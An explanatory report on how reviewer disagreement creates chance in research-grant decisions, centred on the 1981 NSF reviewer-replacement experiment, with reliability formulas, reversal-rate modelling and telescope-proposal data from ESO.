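# Reviewer disagreement and chance in the evaluation of research proposals

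## How are research proposals judged, and what is meant by chance in the result?

In grant peer review, an organisation that funds research asks other researchers to judge the proposals it receives, and uses their judgements to choose which projects to support. Most research funders rely on it in some form. Two American agencies appear throughout the evidence on how well it works. No other public body in the world spends as much on medical and biological research as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), while the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research across science and engineering. In fiscal year 2024 NSF evaluated about 40,000 proposals, collected 187,829 reviews of them and made about 11,000 awards, a success rate (the share of proposals that win funding) of a little over a quarter.

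Reviewers of the same proposal often disagree, and for more than forty years researchers have tried to measure how much this affects the final decision. Their most direct method is the reviewer-replacement experiment, in which a different but comparable set of reviewers judges proposals that have already been reviewed. The researchers then count the reversals, meaning proposals that win funding under one set of reviewers but not the other. In an early experiment on NSF proposals, published in 1981, the decision would have been reversed for 25–30% of proposals, as Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), a survey of experiments on peer review.

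### From proposal to decision

The American system dates largely from the Second World War. *The history and political economy of NIH peer review* (Sampat, 2023) traces the NIH procedure to the Committee on Medical Research, which chose among wartime proposals for work on problems such as malaria, wounds and the production of penicillin. Panels of unpaid specialists graded each proposal A, B, C or "disapprove" for scientific and technical feasibility, and the Committee then considered whether the work would help win the war. The specialists reviewed 951 proposals and recommended 638, and 593 became contracts. NIH kept the practice of judging scientific merit first and more practical concerns later. Its review system has grown from 21 panels and about 800 applications a year just after the war to more than 250 panels and nearly 60,000 applications now.

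NIH's review panels, called study sections, each consist of scientists in one field who judge a batch of applications together. NIH (2026) described the current steps in a notice asking for comments on its scoring. At least three members each read an application closely, write a critique, and give a preliminary score for its likely overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then meets and usually discusses only the half of the applications with the better average preliminary scores. After discussing an application, every voting member gives it a final score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores. Staff at the relevant institute (the National Cancer Institute, for instance) consider that average, the application's percentile rank and the written comments alongside the institute's priorities and budget, then propose a list of awards to the institute's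 leadership.

The first three readers' scores largely determine whether the panel discusses an application at all. These readers currently have more influence than usual, because NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) limits discussion in most meetings to 30–35% of applications to cope with a record number of submissions. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but remain eligible for funding.

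At NSF, a programme officer handles the proposals in each area. Programme officers are scientists, engineers or educators on the agency's staff. They ask outside experts to judge each proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader benefit to society. The officer may collect separate written reviews, convene a panel, or combine the two. Using the reviews as advice, the officer recommends an award or a rejection, and a division director normally approves the recommendation. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists other considerations that can affect the recommendation, including whether a high-risk proposal could transform a field and whether a promising new area needs building up.

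The usual contrast between NSF's written reviews and NIH's study sections is partly out of date. In the programmes that the 1981 experiment covered, a programme director typically based decisions on written ratings from four or five outside experts. By fiscal year 2021, according to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), panels alone reviewed about 69% of proposals, with an average of 3.8 reviewers per proposal. Another 23% went through a panel plus separate written reviews, and only 6% through written reviews alone.

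Members of a panel see many competing proposals and can compare them. With separate written reviews, two rival proposals may have no reviewer in common, and then, as Stafford points out in *Distributed Peer Review*, the funder has only postponed deciding how to compare them. An applicant whose reviewers all happen to be severe markers is at a disadvantage that a programme officer may not notice.

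Few reviewers assess each proposal under either arrangement, and at NSF the number may fall further. NSF (2025) told its staff in December that the minimum number of reviews per proposal would drop from three to two. In rare cases, one of the two may come from inside the agency. NSF also said that programme officers would be able to recommend an award without a panel discussion. It gave a reduced workforce and a backlog from the government shutdown as reasons.

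Whatever its scoring method, a funder usually ends up with a ranking of proposals and too little money to pay for all of them. The funding line is the score or rank above which proposals win funding. Some funders apply it mechanically, while others let staff fund a proposal below it or pass over one above it. NIH has moved towards discretion. In November 2025 it told its institutes to stop relying on fixed lines, which it calls paylines. In August 2026 it proposed to withhold final scores even from programme staff, who would see only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One consideration behind the proposal was that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". Withholding scores doesn't remove the funding line, because the budget still runs out somewhere and the proposed categories have boundaries of their own.

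### Chance, noise and bias

In this report, chance means the part of the outcome that depends on which eligible reviewers the funder happened to pick. Funders don't choose reviewers at random. NSF asks its programme officers to look for special knowledge of the subfield, complementary specialities, and a mix of institutions and ages, and it lets applicants suggest reviewers or ask to avoid some. But in most fields, more people fit that description than the three or four who read a given proposal, and the final selection depends on who was free that month and who answered the email. An applicant who wins with one qualified group of reviewers but would have lost with another has been lucky in this sense, even if every reviewer did the job well.

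Noise is a related idea, meaning unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. It describes the judgements rather than the decision, and noise in the scores need not change any outcome. A disagreement of a point or two can decide whether a proposal close to the funding line is funded, but it makes no difference to one that nearly every competent reader would place far above the line.

Bias is an error that judgements share in one direction. If every eligible reviewer underrates applicants from little-known universities, replacing one reviewer with another does not help such an applicant, and the two panels look consistent. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, also distinguishes chance from bias, both of which peer review brings into the selection. If only some of the eligible reviewers are prejudiced, however, chance determines whether an applicant is assigned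 one of them.

Luck also affects the research itself. Even when reviewers completely agree that an experiment is worth doing, it may fail or turn up something useful that nobody was looking for. Better reviewing could not remove that uncertainty, and reviewer-replacement experiments do not measure it.

A high measured share of chance does not prove that anybody did a bad job. Boudreau argues that careful specialists should be expected to disagree, because years of work on particular methods and problems teach them to notice different things in the same document, especially when the work is near the frontier of a field. On this view, much of the disagreement is structured and informative, and calling it noise is too hasty. That seems right, but if ten experts hold ten defensible opinions and the funder hears three of them, the result still depends on which three. A programme officer may even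 seek out reviewers with different perspectives, and Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) note in *When zero may not be zero* that this could lower agreement while improving the decision.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study reviewers' scores mostly look at reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. The rest comes from the reviewers' standards, tastes, blind spots and off days. In an invented example, three reviewers score the same three proposals from 1 to 10, with 10 the best.

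| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If there is money for only one project, A gets it because it has the best average score. But a funder who asked only Reviewer 2 would have chosen B, and one who asked only Reviewer 3 would have chosen C. The reviewers agree to some extent, since otherwise the averages would be closer together, but the scores within each row still spread over four or five points.

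The usual summary of such a table is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It measures the reliability of a single reviewer's score and equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal. It would be 1 if the three reviewers gave identical scores to each proposal and the proposals differed, and 0 if the proposals' average scores differed no more than random scatter among the reviewers could explain. For the table above it is 0.25, so about a quarter of the variation reflects differences between proposals on which the reviewers agree, although nine scores are far too few for a serious estimate. This simple version of the ICC does not distinguish a reviewer who is harsh with everybody from one who dislikes a particular proposal.

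Funders seldom act on one score. When they average several, some of the reviewers' personal differences cancel out, so the average is more reliable than a single score. The reliability of the average, called panel-mean reliability, is the expected correlation between the averages of two comparable panels judging the same proposals. With three reviewers and an ICC (the reliability of a single score) of 0.25, it is 0.5. Anyone comparing published figures has to check whether they refer to single scores or averages, because the same reviewers can have poor single-score reliability but acceptable panel-mean reliability.

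The ICC also depends on which proposals are in the pool. Removing proposal C from the table leaves two proposals that are closer in quality and lowers the ICC from 0.25 to about 0.03, even though the reviewers' scores for those two haven't changed. A low ICC may therefore mean that reviewers largely disagree, or only that someone had already removed the weak proposals.

Validity, as distinct from reliability, is how well scores track what they are meant to measure, such as the value of the later research. If all three reviewers had given A a 9, B a 5 and C a 2, their reliability would be perfect. But if C then led to the most important discovery of the three, the scores' validity would be poor, and nobody could have known this from the reviewers' agreement.

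### What replacing the reviewers can show

Boudreau sorts the influences on a verdict into four groups: the submission, its author, the reviewers, and the system in which they work (how the funder assigns proposals, what it asks reviewers, and how it combines their answers). In an ideal replacement experiment, only the reviewers change. The second set reads the same text with the same applicant's name on it, applies the same criteria and faces the same funding line. If a proposal wins the first time and loses the second, the change must come from differences between the two sets of reviewers or from the inconsistency each reviewer would show on a second reading. The proposal's quality and any bias common to both sets can't explain it, because they were the same both times.

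In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, after replacing the authors' names and well-regarded departments with invented ones. Three were recognised, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. It is hard to tell why, because the reviewers and the names had both changed, and at least a year and a half had passed since publication. Boudreau adds that these journals rejected around 80% of submissions anyway, so new reviewers might have rejected a similar number under the original names.

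Experiments on grant proposals usually come closer to the ideal but don't reach it. The second review often takes place after the funder has decided, so the reviewers know that no money depends on their scores. The organisers may also recruit more reviewers than the funder did, or choose them differently. Some reversals may therefore come from the changed procedure rather than the change of reviewers, so each experiment needs to be checked for such differences.

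If a second set of reviewers reverses the first set's verdict, the outcome depended on who read the proposal, but even a perfect experiment would not show which verdict was right. That would require an independent measure of the proposal's worth, and Erosheva and colleagues point out that there is no accepted "gold standard" of this kind. Some researchers have used later publications and citations as a substitute, despite the objection that such counts miss novelty and rigour. Two conflicting verdicts may also have been about equally good, because the proposals on either side of the funding line were about equally good.

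Reviewers lack a standard because they are judging work that nobody has done yet. They have to forecast how valuable the research would be if someone funded it. Stafford, a psychologist who studies decision-making, lists several reasons this is hard. The payoff may take decades to arrive. People want different things from research, such as breakthroughs, help with a current social problem or the training of young scientists. Specialists can go on disputing what a project's results mean long after it ends. And there is no common unit for comparing a project in immunology with one on medieval medicine. Boudreau makes the related point that reviewers have to judge new knowledge using the existing knowledge it is supposed to improve on. He applies this to finished journal articles too, but their reviewers have results to look at. Reviewers of a proposal must also guess whether the plan will work,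 and if nobody funds it, there will be no results to check the guess against.

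## What happened when the National Science Foundation's proposals were sent to new reviewers?

The 1981 experiment grew out of a dispute in Congress. In July 1975 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held hearings on NSF's use of peer review. *Congressmen Conlan and Bauman attack NSF peer review*, a news report from the American Institute of Physics, describes the two sides. Critics had ridiculed a number of NSF grants, several in the social sciences, and Representative Robert Bauman of Maryland had attached an amendment to the agency's authorisation bill that would let Congress veto individual grants. John Conlan of Arizona concentrated on secrecy. Applicants who asked for their reviews received paraphrases, and NSF would not tell outsiders who had reviewed a proposal, so nobody outside the agency could check whether a reviewer was an applicant's friend or rival.

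*University Funding* (1987), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office, quotes Conlan's description of NSF's peer review as "an 'old boys' system' where program managers rely on trusted friends". He said that these friends recommended their own friends as reviewers, and that the arrangement stifled new ideas. NSF's director, Guyford Stever, replied that the agency had acted on 21,000 proposals in 1974, with 117,000 reviews, and that nobody claimed the process was perfect. He attributed much of the discontent to tight funding for basic research. NSF was rejecting better proposals than before, and respected scientists who lost began to wonder whether the competition was fair.

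### The Academy's first study

NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the system, and the Academy gave the work to its Committee on Science and Public Policy (COSPUP). According to Boudreau, the committee wanted people who had done empirical research on science, and it found them in the group around sociologist Robert Merton at Columbia University. Stephen Cole, Leonard Rubin and Jonathan Cole began with a statistical study of how NSF made its decisions. They published early results in *Scientific American* in 1977, and the National Science Board (1977), which sets NSF's policy, appended the article to its report to Congress.

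The three researchers studied ten programmes in basic research. They interviewed 70 people involved in the reviewing, read more than 250 proposals with their reviews, and collected data on 1,200 applicants from fiscal year 1975. They reasoned that if Conlan was right, eminent reviewers should be kinder to eminent applicants than other reviewers were, so they sorted applicants and reviewers by the prestige of their departments. Applicants from top departments got slightly better ratings, but generally from reviewers of every rank. Reviewers at high-ranked departments were detectably more lenient towards applicants from similar departments in only one of the ten programmes. Nine facts about an applicant, including age, academic rank, department and citations, together explained only 11% of the variation in ratings.

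The ratings, in turn, largely determined the decision. NSF funded 92% of the applicants with high average ratings from its postal reviewers, about half of those in the middle group, and 10% of those with low ratings.

This was good news for NSF, but NSF's own programme directors (now called programme officers) had picked all the reviewers. A director could have helped a friend by sending the friend's proposal to sympathetic reviewers, and their high ratings would have looked like honest praise. To rule that out, somebody other than NSF had to choose the reviewers.

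### The second set of reviewers

Jonathan and Stephen Cole ran that experiment for the committee and reported it twice in 1981. The longer report, *Peer review in the National Science Foundation* (Cole and Cole, 1981), was written for the Academy. "Chance and Consensus in Peer Review", written with the statistician Gary Simon, appeared in the journal *Science*. NSF supplied 150 proposals it had already decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. In each field it had funded 25 and declined 25.

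For each field, the committee recruited 10 to 18 experts and assigned two of them to each proposal. Garfield (1987), in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, calls these experts surrogate programme directors. They named the people who would review the proposal, which was the part of the official's job that Conlan had complained about. Nobody taking part knew how NSF's reviewers had rated the proposal. The new reviewers used NSF's five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", which the researchers converted to numbers from 10 to 50, with ten points between grades.

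The Coles also tried to hide the applicant's identity from half of the reviewers. They first tried to cut every clue, but proposals contain so much about the applicant's earlier work that this made the text, in Jonathan Cole's words, "almost unreadable". They then removed only the title page, the applicant's own references, the description of the laboratory and other obvious clues. The reviewers still felt that the cuts had seriously damaged the proposals.

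*The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) lists an average of about four new reviews per proposal from people who saw the applicant's name and another four from people who did not. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, worked from the *Science* paper and also arrived at a little under four reviewers on each side. The experiment therefore compared two sets of about the same size, as a reviewer-replacement experiment should. Boudreau instead reports that roughly a dozen new reviews were averaged into one rating and compared with four or five at NSF, which would have made the new average much more reliable. The dozen may include NSF's own reviews, which bring the total to between eleven and thirteen.

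The accounts also conflict over how NSF picked the proposals. Boudreau writes that the declined ones were competitive submissions near the funding line. Such a selection would have lowered measured agreement, because the proposals would have been more alike. According to the Academy report, which Harnad quotes, NSF handed over its "latest" 25 funded and 25 declined proposals of 1976 in each programme, and their average ratings were spread out much like those in the Coles' earlier and larger sample from the same programmes. The report is the more direct source, and by its account nobody selected the declined proposals for being near the funding line.

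### How far the two sets agreed

The correlation between a proposal's average rating from NSF's reviewers and its average rating from the new reviewers was .60 in chemical dynamics, .66 in economics and .62 in solid-state physics. Proposals that NSF's reviewers rated highly generally did well again, but there were many exceptions.

To show what those exceptions could mean for applicants, Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of ratings. They counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad reports reversals in 25% of cases, while Garfield and Boudreau both report 25–30%. The two halves are the same size, so every proposal that moves up displaces another. At a rate of 25%, about six of the 25 proposals in the top half of each field would have lost their places to six from the bottom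 half.

If two rankings were unrelated, about half of the proposals would be in the top half of one and the bottom half of the other, so a quarter is midway between perfect agreement and no relation. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that the proposal and the applicant determined about half of a proposal's fate, and "apparently random elements", which they called the luck of the reviewer draw, determined about half. Whether the numbers justify "half" depends on how luck is measured, but the phrase spread. Science News' *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (1981) was dated the day after the paper was published.

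The results did not support Conlan's charge. Using an analysis of variance, Cole, Cole and Simon found that the two sets of reviewers differed over particular proposals no more than the disagreement within each set would explain. Harnad, who criticised much else in the paper, accepted this result. The Coles also found no sign that an applicant's gender, age or race had influenced the reviewers.

Agreement within each group of reviewers provides a check on the conclusion about NSF's choice of reviewers. Cicchetti calculated the reliability of a single reviewer's rating (the ICC) for each group in each field. Brackets show the average number of reviews per proposal.

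| Field | NSF's reviewers | New reviewers, applicant named | New reviewers, applicant concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | .25 (4.8) | .32 (4.3) | .18 (4.2) |
| Economics | .37 (3.7) | .36 (3.7) | .37 (4.0) |
| Solid-state physics | .32 (3.8) | .34 (3.9) | .33 (4.1) |

If NSF and the Academy were in effect drawing reviewers from the same pool, these figures determine how closely the two sets of averages should match. For the new reviewers who saw the applicant's name, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives expected correlations of about .64 in chemical dynamics, .68 in economics and .65 in solid-state physics. The observed correlations were only .02 to .04 lower, well within the error of a sample of 50. The two sets would have matched much less well if NSF's directors had been steering many proposals to friends or enemies.

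Both sets of reviewers could still have shared a prejudice that went unnoticed. The reviews with the applicant's identity concealed offer slight evidence against this. Cicchetti saw "no obvious differences" between them and the reviews with the name left on, though some reviewers could probably still guess the author. Later evidence also counts against a shared prejudice. In 1994 Congress's audit office examined 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful proposals from five NSF programmes. According to a summary by AIP, scores were unrelated to the applicant's region, academic rank or department's prestige, and researchers from elite institutions made up a somewhat smaller share of the reviewers than of the applicants.

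The physicists' figures are no higher than the economists', and the chemists' are lower, although many people would expect physicists to agree more readily than economists on what good work looks like. These differences between fields could be due to chance, because with 50 proposals and four reviews of each, every figure has a margin of error of around .15 in either direction. The drop to .18 among the chemists who did not know the applicant is also within that margin. Even so, the table rules out close agreement among reviewers in the physical sciences. In all nine cells, well under half of the variation in single ratings came from consistent differences between proposals.

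### Harnad's objections

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thought the findings were important but the language was misleading. He objected above all to the word "reversal", because nobody at NSF or the Academy had made a second funding decision. The researchers had ranked the proposals again and drawn a line through the middle of the new list. Harnad argued that counting the proposals that crossed this line made the results sound more dramatic but added no information to the correlations.

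He was right about the statistics. If ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of .60 to .66 imply that 27–30% of proposals will fall on opposite sides of the two midpoints, which is close to what the researchers counted. The correlations themselves could be predicted from the disagreement among reviewers within each set, as a calculation from Cicchetti's table confirms. The count is still useful because few applicants or members of Congress could say what a correlation of .62 means for a scientist awaiting a grant decision, while a one-in-four chance of landing on the other side of the line is easy to understand. Carrying out the second review also mattered, because the prediction holds only if NSF picked its reviewers without favouritism, which was the point in dispute.

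Harnad's complaint about the sample is weaker. Half of the 150 proposals were successful by design, but in 1975 the three programmes had funded only 36%, 38% and 41% of their new proposals. NSF's officials chose from the whole batch, and Harnad doubted that anyone could infer from an artificial set of 50 what they would have decided with different reviews. The Academy report put the actual success rate close to 50%, without giving data. Even on Harnad's figures, the sample's mixture of stronger and weaker proposals would not have been very different from the real one, so the correlations should be about right. Where the funding cutoff falls matters more. With a success rate nearer 40%, a larger share of the winners would have lost their grants through the same disagreement between reviewers, so the even split probably made the system look steadier than it was.

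He also pointed out that economics used a panel as well as postal reviews, and that the Academy had not repeated the panel review. The Academy report describes this as a limitation of the design in economics. But leaving economics out makes little difference, because its correlation was the highest of the three and the other two were .60 and .62.

The absence of a real programme director is a harder objection to dismiss. The surrogate directors named reviewers but never received the reviews or chose between the proposals. Real directors told the Coles that they relied heavily on the reviewers' written comments, which a ranking by average score leaves out. They also tended to ask for more reviews when the first four disagreed badly, which Harnad took as a sign that disagreement could be useful information to them. Average ratings did not fully account for the directors' decisions. In 1975,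 the ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics and 70% in solid-state physics by one statistical method, but only 54% and 47% by another.

The Coles suspected that directors exaggerated the importance of the comments, or remembered the few borderline cases in which comments had decided the outcome. They also thought that comments and ratings mostly agreed. That may be true of proposals with very high or very low ratings. But the proposals most likely to move between being funded and being turned down are the ones in the middle, where NSF funded about half and the director must often have had to decide on grounds other than the ratings. The Academy report itself described the question as how much funding would change if the new rankings alone determined it, and advised caution because NSF's decisions had not followed its own ratings exactly.

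The experiment measured how much reviewers' average ratings depended on the choice of reviewers. It did not measure how far the directors who made the final decisions corrected for this. A good director might have approved some strong proposals that had been sent to harsh reviewers, but a different director might have weighed the same comments differently and brought in more chance. Harnad saw that only the reviewers' judgement had been tested and thought the consistency of the directors' decisions was the real issue, though neither he nor the Coles had data on it.

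The new reviewers knew that no money depended on their ratings. These averaged 2.53 points lower than those of NSF's reviewers, about a quarter of a grade, and Cole, Cole and Simon accepted that this knowledge might be the reason. If the new reviewers were just more severe in general, the comparison would still hold, because every proposal's rating would fall alike and the ranking would stay the same. Carelessness would have distorted the comparison by scattering the ratings more, but there is little sign of it. The new reviewers who knew the applicant's name agreed with one another about as well as NSF's reviewers had, and in solid-state physics the two groups' ratings varied almost equally around each proposal's average. Harnad himself found it remarkable that the results were so similar.

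His last objection was that the disagreement shouldn't be called "random", because reviewers had reasons for their opinions. Jonathan Cole would probably have agreed. In remarks that Garfield quotes, Cole said that equally qualified reviewers differed "on rational grounds", such as the priority they gave to the subject. But even when reviewers have good reasons to disagree, the outcome still depends on which reviewers are chosen.

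### A more favourable reading

Boudreau finds the results rather encouraging, because two separate groups of reviewers were trying to predict the worth of ambitious research that nobody had yet done, and their average ratings were still clearly related. He says that a proposal one standard deviation better in one review scored about a third of a standard deviation better in the other. This understates the relationship, because a correlation of .60 to .66 implies .60 to .66 of a standard deviation. He also stresses that Cole, Cole and Simon never claimed that chance was the main influence on the outcome, and that they put "consensus" in their title next to "chance".

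Part of his argument assumes that all the proposals were strong and near the funding line, which the Academy report does not support. His other point is more convincing. When a funder has a fixed number of grants, a small change in ratings can move a proposal above several others, so a reversed decision does not necessarily mean that the second group of reviewers thought poorly of a proposal the first group admired.

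In solid-state physics, a single reviewer's rating typically differed from the proposal's average by about 7 points on the 10-to-50 scale. Averaging four reviewers' ratings cuts that to about 3.5 points, and two such averages for the same proposal would typically differ by about 5 points, or half the distance from "good" to "very good". Boudreau is right that the reviewers seldom changed from admiration to contempt, and an applicant might have found the two sets of reviews much alike. But the disagreement mattered for funding because the underlying differences between proposals, which the ratings were supposed to detect, were also only about 5 points. A change of half a grade was therefore enough to move a proposal from one part of the list to another.

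Jonathan Cole concluded that the fewer people who review a proposal, the greater the chance of a reversal. Proposals in the experiment averaged about four reviews in a set, but some had eight and others had only one. Garfield reports that NSF responded by requiring a minimum number of reviewers for every proposal. NSF recently decided to lower that minimum.

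## How does disagreement between reviewers become luck in the decision?

Jonathan Cole's conclusion that fewer reviewers mean more reversals follows from a simple model of what goes into a score. The model also predicts how many reversals to expect and explains why the same 1981 ratings can support quite different claims about how much of the decision is luck.

### What goes into a score

Imagine that every eligible reviewer in a field read the same proposal. The average of all their scores would be the proposal's consensus score. A funder that asks three or four of them is estimating that average from a small sample, which is how Stephen Cole described the process in a comment on Cicchetti's article. The model divides each score into parts:

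score = overall average + proposal effect + reviewer effect + remainder

The overall average is the mean of all the scores in the competition, and the proposal effect is how far this proposal's consensus score lies above or below it. The reviewer effect is how generous or severe this reviewer is with all proposals. The remainder is everything else, such as a special liking for the topic, a misread paragraph or a bad morning. Suppose the overall average is 35 on NSF's 10-to-50 scale. A proposal with an effect of +6, read by a reviewer with an effect of −4 who also dislikes the method (−3), gets 34. The applicant sees a slightly below-average score for a proposal that most reviewers would have scored well above average.

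The proposal effect can differ from merit. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, applied a similar model to requests for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory (ESO). He assumed that each request has a "true grade", which the average of a very large number of referees would reveal, but accepted that this was debatable. He noted that a plan to measure the positions of stars during a total solar eclipse would have ranked very highly in 1916 but would probably do badly today. Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering* that the consensus score also includes any bias the reviewers share, which appears as agreement in an experiment with two panels.

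Reviewer effects distort a ranking more when reviewers grade different sets of proposals. At ESO, all six members of a panel normally graded every request assigned to it, so a severe member lowered all the averages together and did not change the ranking. NSF's postal reviewers each read only some of the competing proposals, so for their ratings it makes sense to add the reviewer effect to the remainder and treat both as disagreement within proposals.

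The reliability of a single score is then a ratio of variances (a variance is an average squared distance from the mean):

r = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

This is the ICC. If two reviewers work independently, it equals the expected correlation between their scores, because the proposal effect is all the scores share.

Averages of a few scores differ partly by luck, so their variance tends to overstate the real variance between proposals. In the invented table of three proposals and three reviewers given earlier, the averages were 7, 5 and 3, which have a variance of 4. Each proposal's scores have a variance of 6 on average. Averaging three scores divides that by three, so luck accounts for 2 of the 4, and real differences between the proposals account for the other 2. So r is 2 / (2 + 6), or .25, the ICC reported for that table.

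For the solid-state physics proposals in the 1981 experiment, the variance was about 24.3 between proposals and 48.9 within them, so r was about .33. The web version of Harnad's article gives the first figure as 243 because it is missing some decimal points. A variance of 243 would make r about .83, but Cicchetti calculated .32 to .34 from the same physicists' ratings.

### Averaging several reviewers

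When a funder averages the scores of k independent reviewers, the proposal effect doesn't change, because they all read the same proposal. Their individual departures from the consensus partly cancel, so the variance within proposals is divided by k. With four physicists, it falls from 48.9 to 12.2, and the reliability of the average is 24.3 / (24.3 + 12.2), or about .67, slightly above the observed correlation of .62.

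The general formula comes from writing the two variances as shares of their total, r and 1 − r. The average of k scores then has a reliability of r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a questionnaire becomes with extra questions, as Evans (2021) illustrates in *Spearman-Brown formula*. Reviewers take the place of questions here. If r is a third, the reliability of the average rises as follows:

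| Reviewers | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | .33 |
| 2 | .50 |
| 3 | .60 |
| 4 | .67 |
| 8 | .80 |
| 16 | .89 |

A second reviewer raises the reliability of the average by .17, but going from eight reviewers to sixteen raises it by only .09. If today's NSF reviewers agree about as much as the physicists did, the recent cut in the minimum number of reviews from three to two lowers the reliability from .60 to .50 for any proposal that gets only the minimum. Laming, another commentator on Cicchetti's article, calculated the same .50 for two journal referees and thought most scientists would find it unacceptably low.

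The formula fits the 1981 data well even when r comes from a different source. Arbuzov used an r of .34 from a pooled analysis of journal reviewing and calculated values of .61 to .67 for panels of three or four reviewers, close to the .60 to .66 observed in the three NSF programmes.

### From correlated scores to reversals

Suppose two comparable panels score the same proposals, and each can fund the top half of its own list. If each panel's average scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between the two sets of averages is enough to predict what share of proposals one panel would fund and the other would reject.

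A drawing helps. Put each proposal on a chart as a dot. Its horizontal position is the first panel's average, and its vertical position is the part of the second panel's average that the first panel's average does not predict. With both axes scaled to the same spread, the dots form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. The first panel's funding line is vertical and passes through the centre, with the winners on its right. The second panel's line passes through the centre too, but at an angle to the first, and the cosine of that angle is the correlation. The reversals are the dots in the two wedges between the lines. Each wedge takes up the angle's share of the full circle, so the two together contain this share of the proposals:

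reversal rate = arccos(correlation) / π

At a correlation of .65, the lines are about 49.5 degrees apart, so the reversal rate is 49.5 out of 180, or 27%. If the panels always agreed, the lines would coincide and there would be no reversals. If their averages were unrelated, the lines would cross at a right angle and the rate would be 50%, as with a coin toss.

### Three shares of luck from the same ratings

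Cole, Cole and Simon attributed about half of a proposal's outcome to luck. The same ratings also give figures of about a third and about 60%. All three are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The table uses a correlation of .65.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate divided by the coin-toss rate of 50% | about half (55%) | When half of the proposals win, how close is the decision to a coin toss? |
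| 1 minus the correlation | about a third (35%) | How much of the variation in a panel's averages comes from its reviewers? |
| 1 minus the squared correlation | about 60% (58%) | How much of the variation in one panel's averages would another panel's averages fail to predict? |

The first calculation produced the phrase that newspapers could use. It describes what happens to applicants, who either get a grant or don't, so it treats a proposal ranked just below the funding line the same as one ranked last. The result does not mean that reviewers judged half of the proposals properly and drew lots for the rest.

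For the scores themselves, a third is the right answer, because the correlation is the reliability of a panel's average and the rest of the variation comes from the reviewers. (For a single physicist's score, with a reliability of .33, that part is two-thirds.)

The 60% figure includes luck in the new reviewers' averages as well as in NSF's ratings, so it overstates the luck in NSF's ratings alone. Harnad squared the three correlations, as researchers commonly do to find how much of one variable another can predict, and was left with 56–64% unaccounted for. Under the model, a panel's average has a correlation of about .81 with the consensus score, so the proposals account for .81 squared, or .65, of the panel's variation. The correlation between two panels is already .81 times .81, because both panels depart from the consensus. Squaring that product counts the Academy reviewers' noise as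 well as that of NSF's reviewers. Laming likewise takes the correlation between two independent judges as the reliability of either judge, without squaring it.

### Why luck gathers near the funding line

Even if reviewers account for only a third of the variation in average scores, they can bring the decision halfway to a coin toss, because many proposals are close enough to the funding line for a small error to change the outcome.

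In solid-state physics, the average of four ratings typically differed from the consensus score by about 3.5 points, while the consensus scores had a standard deviation of about 4.9. Suppose the top half of proposals win. A proposal with a consensus score exactly at the cutoff has an even chance with any panel, so two panels will disagree about it half the time. If its consensus score is 3.5 points above the cutoff, it wins 84% of the time, and two panels disagree about it 27% of the time. At 7 points above, it wins 98% of the time, and two panels disagree less than 5% of the time. Reviewers make errors of the same size in all three cases, so the difference comes from the proposal's distance from the cutoff. About half of all proposals have consensus scores within 3.5 points of the cutoff, and most disagreements between panels are about those proposals.

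Patat's telescope data provide a good test, because ESO's referees graded the requests separately before their panels met. For 163 sessions of six-member panels, he split each panel into two groups of three in all ten possible ways and compared the groups' rankings. When one group put a request in its top quarter, the other group did so 43% of the time. Agreement was 46% for the bottom quarter and about 30% for each of the two middle quarters, barely above the 25% that random ranking would produce. The average correlation between two individual referees' grades was only .22. From that correlation alone, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of .46 between groups of three, and a bell-curve calculation then predicts 46% agreement in the outer quarters and 29% in the middle ones.

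Patat attributes the low agreement in the middle of the list to crowding. Grades there are close together, so the same uncertainty in a grade moves a request past many more competitors than it would near either end. The low agreement doesn't show that referees find ordinary requests harder to judge.

However, the model overestimates agreement about the highest-ranked proposals. It predicts that two groups of three would share 30% of their top tenth, but the ESO groups shared only 22%. Patat found no sign of a set that every panel would have put first, although astronomers told each other that panels could nearly always spot the outstanding requests. A commentary on Cicchetti's article had already warned that overall agreement could overstate reliability around the cutoff, since one lukewarm review may be enough to sink a proposal when money is very tight. The model may therefore somewhat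 overestimate agreement for a funder that supports one proposal in ten.

### How the success rate changes the odds

A correlation doesn't show where the money runs out, which matters a great deal to applicants. The next table gives the chance that a winning proposal would win again with a comparable new panel. The .65 column is close to the 1981 results, and .2 is close to the correlation between two single referees at ESO. The last column is for a funder that draws the winners at random both times.

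| Success rate | Correlation .65 | Correlation .2 | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| 20% | 53% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 43% | 17% | 10% |

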